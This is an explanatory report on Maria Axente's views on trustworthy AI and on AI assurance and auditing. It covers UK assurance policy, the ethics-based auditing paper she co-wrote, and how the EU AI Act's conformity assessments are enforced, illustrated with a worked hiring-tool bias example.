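# Maria Axente on UK AI regulation and AI assurance

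## Who Maria Axente is and what she has said about trustworthy AI

Maria Luciana Axente specialises in responsible AI, which means building and using artificial intelligence in ways that are fair, safe and open to challenge. She worked for about ten years at PwC UK, part of one of the world's largest accounting and consulting networks, where she led work on responsible AI from 2017 and became Head of AI Public Policy and Ethics in 2023. She has sat on standards groups, advised a group of British parliamentarians, and co-written research on auditing AI systems and enforcing the European Union's AI Act. During the same years, the UK government was deciding how to regulate AI, and one of its policies was to encourage a market in firms that check AI systems for others. Axente has argued for checking AI systems, a service that PwC sells.

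Champions Speakers' *Maria Luciana Axente*, a speakers' agency profile, gives the fullest set of dates. Axente began as an entrepreneur in Bucharest, took an MBA at the University of Westminster and worked in digital consulting before joining PwC in 2014 to manage projects on digital and AI strategy. She became Responsible AI and AI for Good Lead in 2017, and in that role co-wrote the firm's Responsible AI toolkit, its method for building ethics into AI. The 2023 post was new, according to AI Commons' *Maria Axente*, and shifted her work towards government. She led PwC's responses to public consultations and, according to PwC UK, its part in policy debates.

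Axente no longer works at PwC. She is now founder and chief executive of a firm called Responsible Intelligence, according to *Maria Luciana Axente*, a page from the UK Open Multimodal AI Network, a research network whose advisory board she sits on. She probably left PwC in 2025. The privacy professionals' association IAPP has a speaker page, *Maria Axente*, that still lists her PwC title beside a talk at a 2025 conference, while the research network's biography for a keynote that year describes her as PwC's former head of AI policy.

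Her outside roles brought her into contact with people who write rules. Jesus College, Cambridge, lists her in *Maria Luciana Axente* as a member of AI groups at BSI and ISO, the British and international standards bodies, and at IEEE, the engineers' association. Such groups write technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Her biographies give no dates for this work, but they date her research post at the college to 2022 and her election as chair of the data and AI committee of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, to 2020. The college lists her as vice chair of that committee.

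Axente also spent four years, from 2019, on the advisory board of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence. Members of the Commons and the Lords form all-party groups around a shared interest, and the groups have no official status within Parliament, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* explains. They are not part of government either, although AIMed's *Maria Axente*, a conference biography, links this one to the "UK Government". The group hears evidence and briefs its members, but it cannot make or approve rules. Her seat gave her access to legislators, but it was not a public office.

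### Assurance and sector-led regulation

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy, and communicating the result to those who rely on it. For example, a company that buys software to rank job applicants cannot tell by looking whether it marks women down, so somebody has to run applications through it, compare the outcomes and write up the findings in a form the company can use. The software's maker or the company can do this, but it is called third-party assurance when an organisation independent of both does it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers all three but emphasises third parties, partly because the public cares as much about who does the checking as about how they do it.

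The UK governs AI through existing regulators, an approach called sector-led regulation. Each regulator applies a shared set of principles in its own field, so financial regulators oversee a bank's lending model and the medicines regulator oversees diagnostic software. The EU chose a single law, the AI Act, which applies across sectors and sets stricter requirements for higher-risk systems.

The UK government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021. That December, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, published a roadmap for building an AI assurance industry. A March 2023 white paper set out the sector-led approach. In November 2023, the government hosted a two-day AI Safety Summit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, judged the summit's progress limited but meaningful.

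### The 2024 talk

Axente described her view of trustworthy AI at Mastering ERP 2024, a conference on enterprise resource planning, the software companies use to keep their accounts, orders and staff records. This account of her talk comes from *Engineering Trust in the Heart of AI*, a report in the trade publication ERP Today that mixes quotation with paraphrase.

Axente began by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a belief that another party will behave ethically and reliably over time. It depends on perception and is easily lost. Trustworthiness consists of qualities that people can examine, such as consistency, transparency and accountability. People may trust a chatbot that is often wrong because it writes fluently, and may distrust a diagnostic tool with years of good results. Axente advised establishing trustworthiness first and basing trust on it. Assurance is therefore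 more than public relations, which can raise trust without changing the system.

She pointed to aviation as a model, citing the system of safety work that supports passengers' trust in it. She argued that AI needs similarly strong governance, and that organisations should manage its risks before harm occurs and demonstrate trustworthiness, which takes more than technical excellence. The comparison has implications beyond those she drew. Public authorities, not airlines, certify aircraft designs and license pilots, and separate investigators publish what went wrong after a crash. If aviation is the model, AI needs good practice inside companies, but much of what else it needs is external and compulsory.

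Axente divided the work of making AI trustworthy into three layers. The first is technical tools, which engineers use to test, monitor and validate a system and to explain their decisions. The second is institutional processes, meaning standard procedures and clear lines of accountability. She observed that many organisations lack a full view of the AI systems they run, so their governance has gaps from the start. She wanted engineers to work with compliance staff and business leaders on common procedures. The third layer is stakeholder engagement, which brings social scientists, policymakers and the people who use the systems into decisions. She said no other technology had needed such complex engagement.

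An anecdote shows why she did not stop at the first layer. Engineers at Microsoft had to choose a definition of fairness for an AI system and hesitated, asking "Who are we to decide?" The choice was difficult because definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and by the employer's own measure 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes selects 60 men and 40 women, which is fair if fairness means equal error rates. If fairness means equal selection rates, the tool has to select, say, 50 of each, so it rejects ten qualified men and accepts ten unqualified women. Testing can establish which definition a tool meets, but not which one the employer should choose. Axente's answer was that organisations should set the ethical boundaries, since engineers may unintentionally introduce their own biases, but that engineers should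 still have a voice in the discussion. She also mentioned work by the Turing Institute and techUK on citizen juries, in which ordinary people discuss where AI belongs in sensitive fields such as recruitment and medical diagnosis.

In ERP Today's account, she did not say who should verify an organisation's checks. An organisation could follow all of her advice, choose its own definition of fairness, test its own system against it and publish a favourable result. An outside assessor would help, but the UK still has no settled way for customers to tell a good assessor from a bad one. The UK government conceded in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of assurance services is "currently unclear". Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them. Assessors also complain that the firms they examine withhold information about their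 systems to protect trade secrets or security. The government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals and judged the market too immature for the other two.

### Companies, incentives and the wait for rules

ERP Today's report ends with advice, in the reporter's words, that organisations should adopt responsible AI practices on a small scale while they await broader regulation. Axente herself had made a similar point three years earlier, in April 2021, at an online session on AI governance transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021). She said that regulation would take a lot of time to create and that governments should also use "smart policy" and incentives for the right behaviour, including negative ones. She spoke five months before the National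 AI Strategy was published, so her remarks cannot count as a comment on it or on later government publications.

Wendell Wallach, who chaired the conversation, asked Axente whether companies would put their duty to shareholders second where AI could be dangerous or destabilising. She replied, "Call me an optimist, but I will say definitely." She explained that chief executives felt pressure from social movements and consumers, that companies increasingly wanted to align profit with purpose, and that small and medium-sized firms in particular had begun to see responsible AI as a competitive advantage. She also told the journalist Jennifer Schenker, in *Interview Of The Week*, that firms that use AI responsibly gain the loyalty of customers and shareholders, while other firms damage their brands.

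The evidence she gave in 2021 only weakly supports the conclusion. It came from PwC's conversations with clients and its yearly survey of close to 5,000 chief executives, so it records what executives say about themselves. One survey finding even counts against the conclusion, since AI had dropped off the executives' list of priorities. Axente's explanation was that they thought they had already done enough. She did acknowledge that some companies would not give up their privileges willingly and that outside pressure had to continue.

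The sharpest objection at that session came from Christina Colclough, who works on workers' rights and founded the Why Not Lab. Axente had written in the event's chat that more and more companies were setting up ethics boards. Colclough answered that she saw no value in boards that leave out the people an AI system affects, and that many audits and impact assessments happen in legal compliance departments without any dialogue. Axente replied that companies were doing what was needed but that results would take time, after 15 to 20 years in which designers had left ethics out. Her reply addressed the pace of change but not Colclough's complaint about who has a say. The third layer of the 2024 talk comes closer to addressing that complaint, though consulting users is still much less than the shared control over workplace systems that Colclough was asking for.

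In a later interview with European Business Magazine, conducted by a speakers' agency, Axente warned that company AI policies can end up "buried in a handbook". She said that training matters, but that staff also need to feel safe questioning AI and to have the choice not to use it. She described workshops in which employees work through realistic dilemmas in procurement or marketing, and ended her answer by recommending her own firm.

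### Her professional interest

PwC had a commercial stake in these questions throughout her time there. It has sold advice on responsible AI for years, and in July 2025 PwC UK (2025) added formal independent assurance, in an announcement that does not mention Axente. PwC also helped to fund the parliamentary group she advised. The Big Innovation Centre runs the group's secretariat, and the register reproduced by Parallel Parliament lists PwC among the organisations that paid for the secretariat in 2017–18 and again from January 2020 to January 2025, alongside Deloitte, the British Standards Institution and others. Those periods overlap with most of her time on the advisory board. The link seems to have ended since, as the board listed in APPG AI's 2026 brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, includes neither Axente nor anyone from PwC.

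Axente's commercial interest doesn't make her wrong. Whether trustworthiness should come before trust doesn't depend on who pays her, and people with no service to sell also argue for outside checks on AI. Nor does the interest predict her view of regulation, because consultancies find work both in voluntary good practice and in helping clients comply with new law. It is more relevant to the remedies she chooses, since someone whose employer sells advice and checks has reason to see problems as ones that advice and checks can solve, and may give less thought to a ban, a public inspectorate or not using AI at all. It also affects how much weight to give her reports of client behaviour, which are a supplier's impressions of its customers. She still has this interest after leaving PwC, because Responsible Intelligence works in the same field.

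### The record of her views

Her most detailed arguments are in two papers she co-wrote, one on ethics-based auditing and one on how the EU would enforce its AI Act. The positions in them are joint, and readers can't tell which sentences are hers. PwC has also published material that names her as a contact, such as a briefing on the 2023 white paper, which gives the firm's views. She also co-edited Régis, Denis and colleagues' *Human-centered AI* (2024), a collection of 29 chapters for policymakers, auditors and users, but editing a chapter does not mean she agrees with its argument.

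Axente's own statements come mainly from talks and interviews, including several podcasts. The subjects of *AI Development and Cultural Values with Maria Luciana Axente*, an episode of Regulating AI, included voluntary commitments and what AI governance can learn from other industries. A July 2025 episode of The Tech Humanist Show (2025) covered the differences between British and American regulation. Most of this material concerns how an organisation should behave, whatever the law is.

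No direct public statement by Axente on the National AI Strategy, the assurance roadmap, the white paper or the summit has come to light, nor has any parliamentary evidence in her name. This may be partly because she led PwC's replies to government consultations in her last job there, so any opinion she held on a particular proposal could have gone out under the firm's name.

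## The 2021 AI assurance roadmap and her case for auditing

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year programme published in September 2021, included a plan for an AI assurance roadmap. Ministers gave the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) three months to produce the roadmap, and the CDEI published it on 8 December.

In the strategy, the government also gave its reasons for sector-led regulation. Identifying which part of a system counts as AI is hard, and uses differ so much that a general law would still leave regulators to work out the detail case by case. Existing regulators had already started and could act before anyone agreed on rules for every sector. The government admitted that regulators might make contradictory demands of the same company, and that some problems might fall outside every regulator's remit. It left open whether to add cross-sector rules and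 promised a white paper on the question. Assurance suits this arrangement because it doesn't depend on a single law or regulator. A bank and a hospital answer to different authorities, but both can buy a test of whether a model works as its maker claims.

In a foreword to CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the technology minister Chris Philp presented assurance as a "market-based complement to more formal regulation". Regulators and standards bodies decide what an AI system must achieve, and assessors check whether it does. Regulators can then keep their limited staff for cases that are risky, disputed or new.

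In an extended version of the roadmap, CDEI suggested that assurance could not only complement regulation but also be an alternative to formal compliance where good rules are hard to write. Assessors would then rely on industry codes, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values. A company that fails a check against its own values can carry on as before, without having to deal with a regulator as it would if it failed a check against a legal requirement. CDEI's 2022 blog post *From Roadmap to Reality* describes a strong assurance industry as a key component of "light-touch and pro-innovation governance".

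The roadmap was also industrial policy. CDEI wanted a "thriving and effective" assurance industry within five years, with established professional services firms working alongside start-ups, and thought it could be worth several billion pounds. Its model was the British cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 people in 2019. CDEI took its figure for AI's economic benefits from Axente's employer, PwC, which estimated that AI would add 10.3% to UK GDP between 2017 and 2030. PwC was also the kind of firm that stood to gain from the roadmap.

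CDEI set six priorities:

- **Demand.** Companies that build, buy or use AI should ask for evidence about it. In 2021 they did so mostly when their reputation was at risk.
- **Market.** A range of competing firms should supply that evidence. The existing market was small and fragmented, and mainly served developers.
- **Standards.** Standards bodies should agree on how to measure risks such as bias, and on how an organisation should manage them.
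- **Professionalisation.** Accreditation and professional bodies should find ways to vouch for assessors, or to "check the checkers".
- **Regulation.** Regulators should turn their concerns about AI into requirements that an assessor can test.
- **Independent research.** Companies should open their systems to outside researchers, as they do in cyber security, where some pay outsiders who report flaws.

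### The case for ethics-based auditing

Axente's own contribution is a paper with Jakob Mökander, then at the Oxford Internet Institute. *Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021) appeared online on 27 October, about six weeks before the roadmap. The journal had accepted it on 6 September, before the strategy came out, so it is a parallel argument and can't be a comment on either document.

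The paper is about automated decision-making systems, which are software that makes or informs decisions about people. Mökander and Axente start by claiming that organisations' methods for overseeing human decisions often fail when applied to such systems. CDEI gave three reasons why AI is hard to oversee. Systems act with some autonomy, so it is hard to hold a particular person accountable for harm. They are complex, so people often can't trace an output to its cause. They also operate at a scale that makes it hard to settle whose values should apply. In recruitment, for example, a manager can ask a recruiter why she turned someone down, and the prejudices of twenty recruiters may partly cancel out. But if twenty employers use the same model, they all get the same mistake, and perhaps none of them can explain it.

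Mökander and Axente propose ethics-based auditing as the remedy. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper without Axente, defines it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The norms can go beyond the law, so a lawful system can still fail an audit. Somebody has to state them before an auditor can start. For Mökander and Axente, the purpose of auditing is to help organisations verify what they claim about their systems and to give the people affected a justification for the decisions they receive.

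Mökander and Axente describe this kind of auditing as "soft" yet "formal". The auditor follows a set procedure and leaves a record, but has no legal power over the result. The auditor's main job is to prompt ethical discussion at key moments in a system's development and to make sure there is enough documentation to answer later questions. This differs from CDEI's model of assurance, which comes from accounting, where the assessor tests evidence against agreed criteria and gives a conclusion that a third party can rely on. Mökander and Axente put more weight on what happens inside the organisation. That makes sense for ethical questions with no agreed answer, but it doesn't stop a team from discussing a problem, documenting the discussion and releasing the system anyway.

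The next step in their argument concerns where an audit should intervene. They treat a decision-making system as part of a larger arrangement of people, rules and technology. An audit therefore has to connect with every level of an organisation's governance and every phase of the software's life. For an employer with a shortlisting tool, that could mean the following:

| Where the auditor looks | What the auditor might ask |
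|---|---|
| Board | What has the company promised about fair hiring? |
| Policies and approval | Who turned that promise into rules, and who approved the tool? |
| Staff and incentives | Can recruiters overrule the tool, and do their targets discourage it? |
| Complaints | Where can a rejected applicant go, and who reads the complaint? |
| Specification | What did the company tell the developer a good candidate is? |
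| Data and development | Whose past decisions did the model learn from? |
| Testing and release | Which groups did the developer compare, and who accepted the results? |
| Use and redesign | Who monitors the shortlists, and what would make the company change or withdraw the tool? |

The questions depend on each other. An auditor who examines only the software would miss recruiters who accept every ranking because their manager rewards speed, while a review of the policies alone would miss a model trained on ten years of biased hiring. Mökander and Axente conclude that auditing's main function is to inform, formalise, assess and connect an organisation's existing governance structures. Axente's 2024 talk takes a similar approach, with layers of technical tools and institutional processes.

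They mainly ask policymakers for standardised reporting formats, help with exchanging knowledge, guidance on resolving conflicts between values, and an independent body to oversee ethics-based auditing. The last is a large request for a "soft" mechanism. It implies that auditing can stay voluntary for companies and still need a public institution, or something like one, to ensure it is done honestly.

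### How the paper compares with the six priorities

The closest match is on standards. CDEI wanted common ways of measuring risk, and Mökander and Axente wanted common ways of reporting. Comparing companies requires both, because they could otherwise calculate the same figure differently or leave it out of their reports.

Mökander and Axente shared CDEI's concern about professionalisation but differed on the remedy. CDEI looked to existing organisations, including the accreditation service UKAS, the computing institute BCS and the accountants' institute ICAEW, and said it was too early to choose a model. Mökander and Axente wanted an independent body to oversee the audits themselves. Accreditation can establish that an assessor is competent, but an oversight body could also check whether the assessor had asked the client difficult questions.

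The two sets of proposals match less closely on regulation. CDEI asked regulators for requirements that assessors can test, whereas Mökander and Axente asked for guidance on what to do when values conflict. Such guidance is harder to provide, and CDEI suggested that some questions of fairness might have to be left to individual judgement. On research, the paper's call for knowledge exchange fits CDEI's wish for closer links between companies and outside experts, though CDEI also wanted those experts to have access to the systems.

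None of the paper's four main requests is meant to create demand or a market. Ethics-based auditing would work through a company's existing structures, so it doesn't depend on a new industry the way the roadmap does. The paper also gives more prominence to the people whom systems judge, since explaining decisions to them is one of its two purposes. CDEI's table of roles gives "N/A" for affected individuals' role in demonstrating trustworthiness and lists them as people who need enough information to exercise their rights.

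### An invented example: auditing a hiring tool

Suppose a tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so a woman's chance of selection is two-thirds of a man's. An auditor can calculate this in minutes and can also rule out luck, because a gap this large would occur less than once in a million times if both groups had the same chance of selection.

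Now suppose experienced recruiters read all 2,000 applications and judge 360 of the men and 240 of the women suitable. The tool had shortlisted 270 of those men and 180 of those women, so it found 75% of the suitable candidates in each group. The supplier can cite the 75% to advertise equal treatment, a critic can point to the 30% and 20%, and both sets of figures are correct. The 75% also depends on the recruiters' judgment. If they underrate women, more than 240 women were suitable, and the equal percentages hide a bias.

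An auditor can report all these figures but needs an agreed standard to determine which ones matter and how large a gap is acceptable. CDEI distinguished between measurement standards, which define how to calculate something, and performance standards, which set a threshold. It wanted standards bodies to agree on a few bias measures first and expected the acceptable limits to vary with the context. Under a rule of thumb from American employment practice, a selection ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign, and this tool would fall below that threshold. Britain's Equality Act 2010 contains no such number, but CDEI hoped that common measures would clarify how to interpret the Act.

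The auditor also needs information from the employer and the developer. The selection rates require only the outcome of each application and the applicant's sex, although an employer that collects little personal data for the sake of privacy may not have recorded the second. Finding the cause takes more. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government listed what assessors may need, and for this tool the list would include:

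- a statement of what the tool should and shouldn't do
- the training data and the tool's outputs
- the algorithm and the model's parameters
- records of monitoring, updates and repairs
- documents that show who manages the tool and how

Some assessors need to see the inner workings of a model, while others need only documents. An auditor who sees only a hiring model's outputs could show that women do worse, but probably couldn't tell whether the cause is old hiring decisions, a badly chosen definition of a good candidate or last month's update.

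A test can also miss flaws in the tool's requirements. CDEI noted that most accidents involving software come from such flaws, not from errors in coding or testing. If the employer asked for candidates who resemble its current managers, and most of those are men, the tool may favour men while doing exactly what the employer ordered. This is a good argument for the early intervention points in Mökander and Axente's scheme.

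### The trouble with weak audits

A bad audit can be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to trust a system they shouldn't. The employer in the example could hire an assessor, ask only about the 75%, and publish a certificate that contains nothing false. CDEI called this ethics washing, where companies choose checks to improve their reputation, and Mökander and Axente discuss a similar risk called "bluewashing". CDEI also warned that certification without an agreed standard can create false confidence. It said AI "auditing" at the time had no commonly accepted standards and was closer to advice, because it relied so heavily on the auditor's judgement.

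Standards alone wouldn't solve this. CDEI's examples of failure come from mature industries with plenty of rules. Volkswagen programmed cars to produce false emissions figures during tests, and before the 2008 financial crisis credit rating agencies gave their top grade to mortgage securities that later became almost worthless. The agencies were separate companies from the banks whose products they rated, but those banks paid them. An AI assessor is in a similar position if the client chooses the assessor, sets the scope and decides whether anyone else sees the report.

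CDEI's answer was to combine independent assessors, accreditation and clearly defined requirements across all the relevant risks, and to have someone hold companies to account. It added that when a judgement is subjective, the person relying on the assessment must at least agree with the criteria. That would stop a supplier from choosing a flattering measure to show an employer. It would do less to protect rejected applicants, who rely on the tool being fair but are not customers of the supplier or the employer.

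Mökander and Axente's answer is documentation, standard reports and the independent overseer. A standard report would make the missing 30% and 20% easier to notice, and an overseer could ask why they were missing. This deals with the conflict of interest more directly than accreditation does. But the overseer would need access and some power over poor auditors. A company could also still avoid the process by not commissioning an audit, which is a strong reason to make some checks compulsory for high-risk uses.

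### What became of the plans

The five years CDEI gave itself end in December 2026. The industry has grown. In 2025 the UK government counted 524 companies in the assurance market, about 12,500 jobs and just over £1 billion in gross value added for 2024. It thought gross value added could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Large professional services firms have entered the market, as CDEI intended in the roadmap, including PwC UK, which launched its service in July 2025.

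Quality has not kept up with growth. The government conceded that it couldn't tell how good the services were, and cited World Privacy Forum research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Technical standards were still developing four years after CDEI had made them a priority.

There was also a shortage of skills. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, which supports Mökander and Axente's broad view of the job. There was no clear route into the job, and assurance firms trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

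These gaps changed the order of the plan. In 2021 CDEI expected that accrediting services such as certification schemes would be a practical first step. In 2025 the government put individual assessors first instead, partly because it feared that certifying methods too early would suggest a consensus that didn't exist. This concern is close to CDEI's own warning about false confidence.

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which is responsible for this, started in June 2026. The science and technology department convened it and BCS leads it, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need from clients. A professional certificate may follow, probably for auditors first.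 Although techUK leads the consortium's industry group and has good reason to be positive about it, it wrote that there was demand for assurance but no profession yet able to deliver it credibly. techUK's *One year on*, which reviews progress since the 2025 roadmap, describes all three tasks as still under way.

The consortium meets Mökander and Axente's request for knowledge exchange better than their request for independent oversight. Its code will be voluntary, and industry has a formal role in the work. The overseer they wanted would have to be able to criticise the assessors.

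Work on measurement is also at an early stage. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement with support from the government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. In September 2026 it was still asking which testing problems to take on first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Crick points out that buyers need to know how far a test result applies to their own data and working methods. The hiring tool, for example, might treat men and women alike at one company but not at another.

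Access to information may prove the hardest problem, because better training and standards don't oblige a company to open its systems. The government has suggested information-sharing guidelines and secure environments where an assessor can examine a model without taking a copy away. Secure environments address the worry about trade secrets, but a company that expects bad results may still refuse access. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced models, has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But even it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A small assurance firm has less bargaining power, because the company withholding the information is also its client.

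## Her analysis of how the EU AI Act would be enforced

In April 2021, five months before the UK published its strategy, the European Commission proposed a law that would make some checks on AI compulsory. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) examines how the EU would enforce it. Jakob Mökander was the main author. Axente, the legal scholar Federico Casolari and the philosopher Luciano Floridi contributed equally, so the views belong to all four. The preprint identifies Axente by her seat on the parliamentary group's advisory board, not her job at PwC. The published article reports no conflict of interest, although more AI auditing in Europe would mean more work for firms like PwC.

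### The proposal

The European Commission sorted AI systems by risk. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as general-purpose social scoring and most police use of live facial recognition in public places. Providers would have to meet strict requirements before selling high-risk systems, such as tools that select job applicants or decide who gets into a school. The Commission expected most AI to pose little or no risk and to fall outside the rules, apart from a few disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Commission's *AI Act*, an explanatory web page, now lists systems with such duties as a separate risk level, for a total of four.

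Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. It has to manage foreseeable risks, test the system, use suitable data and give users clear instructions. Two mechanisms enforce these duties. A conformity assessment checks before sale that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. Post-market monitoring requires the provider to track how the system performs in use. Mökander and colleagues interpreted both as forms of auditing, though the Act uses other names for them.

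### A hiring tool's route to market

A company that wants to sell the hiring tool from the earlier example in the EU first has to find out who assesses it. If the AI were part of a medical device or a toy, it would be assessed under existing product safety law, which usually involves an outside body. Recruitment software is a stand-alone system, and Mökander and colleagues wrote that providers of such systems could either assess the systems themselves or go to an outside body. Self-assessment was open only to systems that fully complied. Mökander and colleagues found this circular, because a provider can't know whether a system complies until someone has assessed it.

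The adopted Act offers that choice only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and only where official technical standards exist, as Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*. Providers of other stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. The company with the hiring tool therefore does its own check, in roughly these steps:

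1. It sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the tool.
2. It compiles technical documentation that states the tool's purpose, describes how the company built it, justifies the main design choices and includes a monitoring plan.
3. It compares all this with the legal requirements and corrects any failings.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE mark that allows sale across the EU.
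5. It registers the tool in an EU database.

Nobody outside the company needs to have examined the tool by this point. National authorities can ask for the documents, and the Commission proposed fining companies that give misleading answers up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A facial recognition company that chose outside assessment would go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation, and issues a certificate if both are satisfactory. The certificate for this kind of system lasts at most four years, and the notified body audits the company periodically during that time.

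Once employers are using the hiring tool, it has to log its operations automatically. The logs may be stored on an employer's computers, so the provider needs an arrangement for getting information from its customers. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and must correct or withdraw a tool that no longer complies. Monitoring also includes what Mökander and colleagues call impact auditing, which examines a system's effects on people. A tool might pass every test before release and still reject good candidates at an employer whose applicants differ from those in the training data.

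National authorities supervise most providers, and a European AI Board coordinates the authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, gave some of this supervision to the European Commission's AI Office. If one company develops both a general-purpose AI model and a hiring tool based on it, the AI Office alone supervises the tool. The office can inspect the company's premises, order access to the tool and impose fines.

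### The verdict and the seven points

Mökander and colleagues called the proposal "a good starting point". They disagreed with critics who thought it would stifle innovation and with those who thought it was too lenient on large technology companies. They liked the focus on risk because it makes a system's use more important than whether it is labelled "AI". They also wanted the EU to say openly that it was creating a system of AI auditing, and to plan for it.

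They asked for changes or clarification on seven points, some of which the EU addressed in the final text:

| Point | Problem in the 2021 proposal | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of abstraction | Some requirements were too idealistic to test, such as data "free of errors" | Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| Material scope | The definition of AI included ordinary statistics, while the high-risk list left out uses such as setting insurance premiums | The definition is narrower, and the list includes pricing for life and health insurance |
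| Conceptual precision | Terms such as "subliminal techniques" and "causal link" were vague | The ban on manipulation refers to significant harm, and the Commission has published guidelines on the bans |
| Procedural guidance | Nobody could tell how long to keep logs or how often notified bodies should audit | Providers keep logs for at least six months, but there is no fixed interval for audits |
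| Institutional mandate | The Board's role was unclear, the Commission had too much control over it, and nobody checked voluntary codes of conduct | Member states run the Board, but there is still no independent check on the codes |
| Resolving tensions | Providers had no guidance on conflicts between values, or between definitions of fairness | Providers may use sensitive data to detect bias, but have no general rule for choosing between definitions |
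| Checks and balances | Most providers would assess themselves, out of public view | Self-assessment remains, though some users must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights |

The Act's rule on sensitive data shows how a law can settle a conflict between values, in this case privacy and fairness. Testing whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data if no other data would do, and requires them to delete it afterwards. In 2026 the EU extended this permission to employers and other users, but they must still decide whether fairness means equal selection rates or equal error rates.

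### From vague concepts to testable criteria

Mökander and colleagues emphasised two of the seven points. One was the need to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. Like CDEI, they thought an audit needs an agreed standard. They also warned that companies treat rules they can't put into practice as a box-ticking exercise.

If the hiring tool learned from 50,000 old applications, an auditor could verify the requirement for error-free data only by checking every record. A limit of 1% is much easier to test. If 1% of the records were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The auditor would still need a definition of an error. A mistyped date of birth clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a prejudiced manager's rejection of a good candidate does, because the record is accurate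 but the tool will still learn from it.

The EU leaves most such definitions to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them can presume that its system complies with the requirements they cover. Other methods are allowed but carry more legal risk, so most companies will probably use the standards. The standards could give auditors the benchmarks that Mökander and colleagues wanted, but the committees that write them will have to make partly political decisions, such as how large a gap to allow between men's and women's selection rates. Berendt and colleagues object that large companies dominate these committees, while civil society groups have no vote and often lack the money and expertise to take part.

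### The Act in December 2026

The standards are late, and the EU has postponed the high-risk duties partly for that reason. Another reason was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The main dates are now:

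- **February 2025:** the first eight bans took effect, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work.
- **August 2026:** most transparency duties began to apply. The amendments did not defer these or the existing duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, points out.
- **2 December 2026:** a ninth ban took effect, on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A grace period also ended for older generative systems, whose output must now carry a mark showing that it is artificial.
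- **2 December 2027:** the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will begin.
- **2 August 2028:** the duties on high-risk AI in regulated products will begin.

Providers of hiring tools do not have to carry out conformity assessments yet, and some may avoid them for years. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole product line if the provider has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit, so companies have an incentive to release tools before the duties begin. Mökander and colleagues complained in 2021 that the threshold for a significant change was unclear. This matters more now because providers may update a hiring tool every few weeks and will have to decide which updates are significant.

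The European Union also simplified some duties. Smaller companies may use a shorter form for technical documentation, and the Commission will publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans instead of a binding one. The rules on self-assessment for hiring tools did not change. Raposo, who thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). In her view, the EU had only gained time.

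### The dispute over self-assessment

Second, Mökander and colleagues stressed the weakness of internal checks. The Commission allowed them because few people knew how to audit AI and because a provider is best placed to fix problems early in development. Mökander and colleagues added that outside auditors often can't see a company's internal processes and so have little influence on design. But internal auditors may collude with the colleagues they check, and a company rushing to release a product has reason to be lenient with itself.

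They suggested making providers publish more about their assessments, including the trade-offs they made, or having independent third parties carry out ad hoc audits of quality management systems. They didn't ask for an outside assessment of every system. Ad hoc audits would need fewer assessors than compulsory approval, and any provider could be audited. However, they would examine a company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still build a biased tool.

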